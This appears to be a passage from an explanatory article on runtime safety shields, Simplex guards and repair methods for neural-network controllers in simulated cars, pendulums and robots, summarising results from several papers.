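Even the well-tuned shields slowed the networks considerably. The networks took an average of 13.3 steps to settle when unguarded and 23.6 with a shield, while the shields' linear rules alone took 25.1. Shielding thus removed almost nine-tenths of the networks' speed advantage over the linear rules. By this measure, a guarded network is hardly better than the simple rule, though Shi and colleagues conclude that the networks are still essential.

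A shield can also work during training, when trial and error may be dangerous. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool for this that can either restrict the learner's options before it chooses a command or correct the command afterwards.

### What a guard depends on

A guard's guarantee depends on its model of the plant, so there is still a safety reason to keep the main controller simple. In the car example, if the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 55 metres to stop from 21 m/s. It has 49.75 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s even though the guard followed its rule exactly. A more cautious guard that assumed 3 m/s² would have to start braking from 20 m/s while the obstacle was still 67 metres away, even on a dry road.

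Such caution can leave the main controller with little to do. In 100 simulated cruise-control trials by Miller and colleagues, a guard based on reachable sets let the main controller act only 19.5% of the time. A switching rule trained by reinforcement learning raised this to 65.3%, and neither guard allowed a failure. But the learned rule is a network with about 533,000 parameters, which makes the guard opaque when it was supposed to be the part of the system that was easy to check. Miller and colleagues' safety proof applies only to the best possible switching rule, which training is not guaranteed to find.

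When the plant changes, the guard may have to change too. After making a pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, Zhu and colleagues needed 581 seconds to produce a new shield, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network. This speed is an advantage only once someone has noticed that the plant has changed.

The guard also has to decide before the next command is due. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex guard on a physical mobile robot whose main controller was trained by imitation. They did most of the safety calculations in advance, so each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

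Jäger and colleagues also describe problems other guards can have. Near the edge of the safe region, a safety filter may switch on and off rapidly, which makes the plant jerk and wears out its motors. Some guards blend the two controllers' commands to avoid this, but the commands can cancel out. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

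### Repairing the controller instead

A network that rarely needs correcting avoids many of these problems. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, therefore use the guard's interventions as training data for the network. They first calculate a limit on how much interventions can cost. In a run of H steps, the extra cost is at most

p₁·H + p₂·(H − 1) + p₃·H(H − 1)/2

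where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of at least one, two and three interventions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the extra cost can grow with the square of the run's length. But they also scale the cost of each step to at most 1, so the total can grow only in proportion to the length. If three interventions are certain in a run of 100 steps, the formula gives 5,149, although the cost cannot exceed 101.

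Zhou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that interventions have drawbacks. A network drove a simulated car at 8 metres per second until it skidded on a frictionless patch. The guard had to bring the car back into its lane within five seconds. They compared this guarded network with two repaired networks, one that copied the guard's corrections and one that also stayed as close as possible to the original network.

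| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original network with guard | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Repaired by copying the guard | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Repaired with minimal changes | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

Without the guard, the original network kept up its speed but left the lane and did not return. Both repaired networks recovered without it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the slippery patch, the network that copied the guard still steered inwards and briefly crossed the lane boundary, while the one with minimal changes stayed in its lane.

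Repair also reduced the need for the guard, which was too slow for a real car. The guard's calculations took an average of 0.39 seconds, but the car needed a command every 0.03 seconds. The network took 0.0003 seconds. However, Zhou and colleagues considered a network repaired once the guard stopped intervening in a small set of test runs, which does not prove that the network will never need the guard again.

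*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the proof as well. Its method is for lasting changes, such as a new obstacle in a mine, where a guard would have to intervene every time the machine passed. The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the original controller and barrier certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the certificate. If that fails, it tries adjusting the controller too, and it retrains both only if neither adjustment works. It must also prove that the machine can enter and leave the box safely.

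The method restored the proof for all five new obstacles in four simulated tasks, usually within tens of seconds, and reduced the reward by an average of 16.2%. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases. But the repair can begin only after the machine's sensors detect the obstacle.
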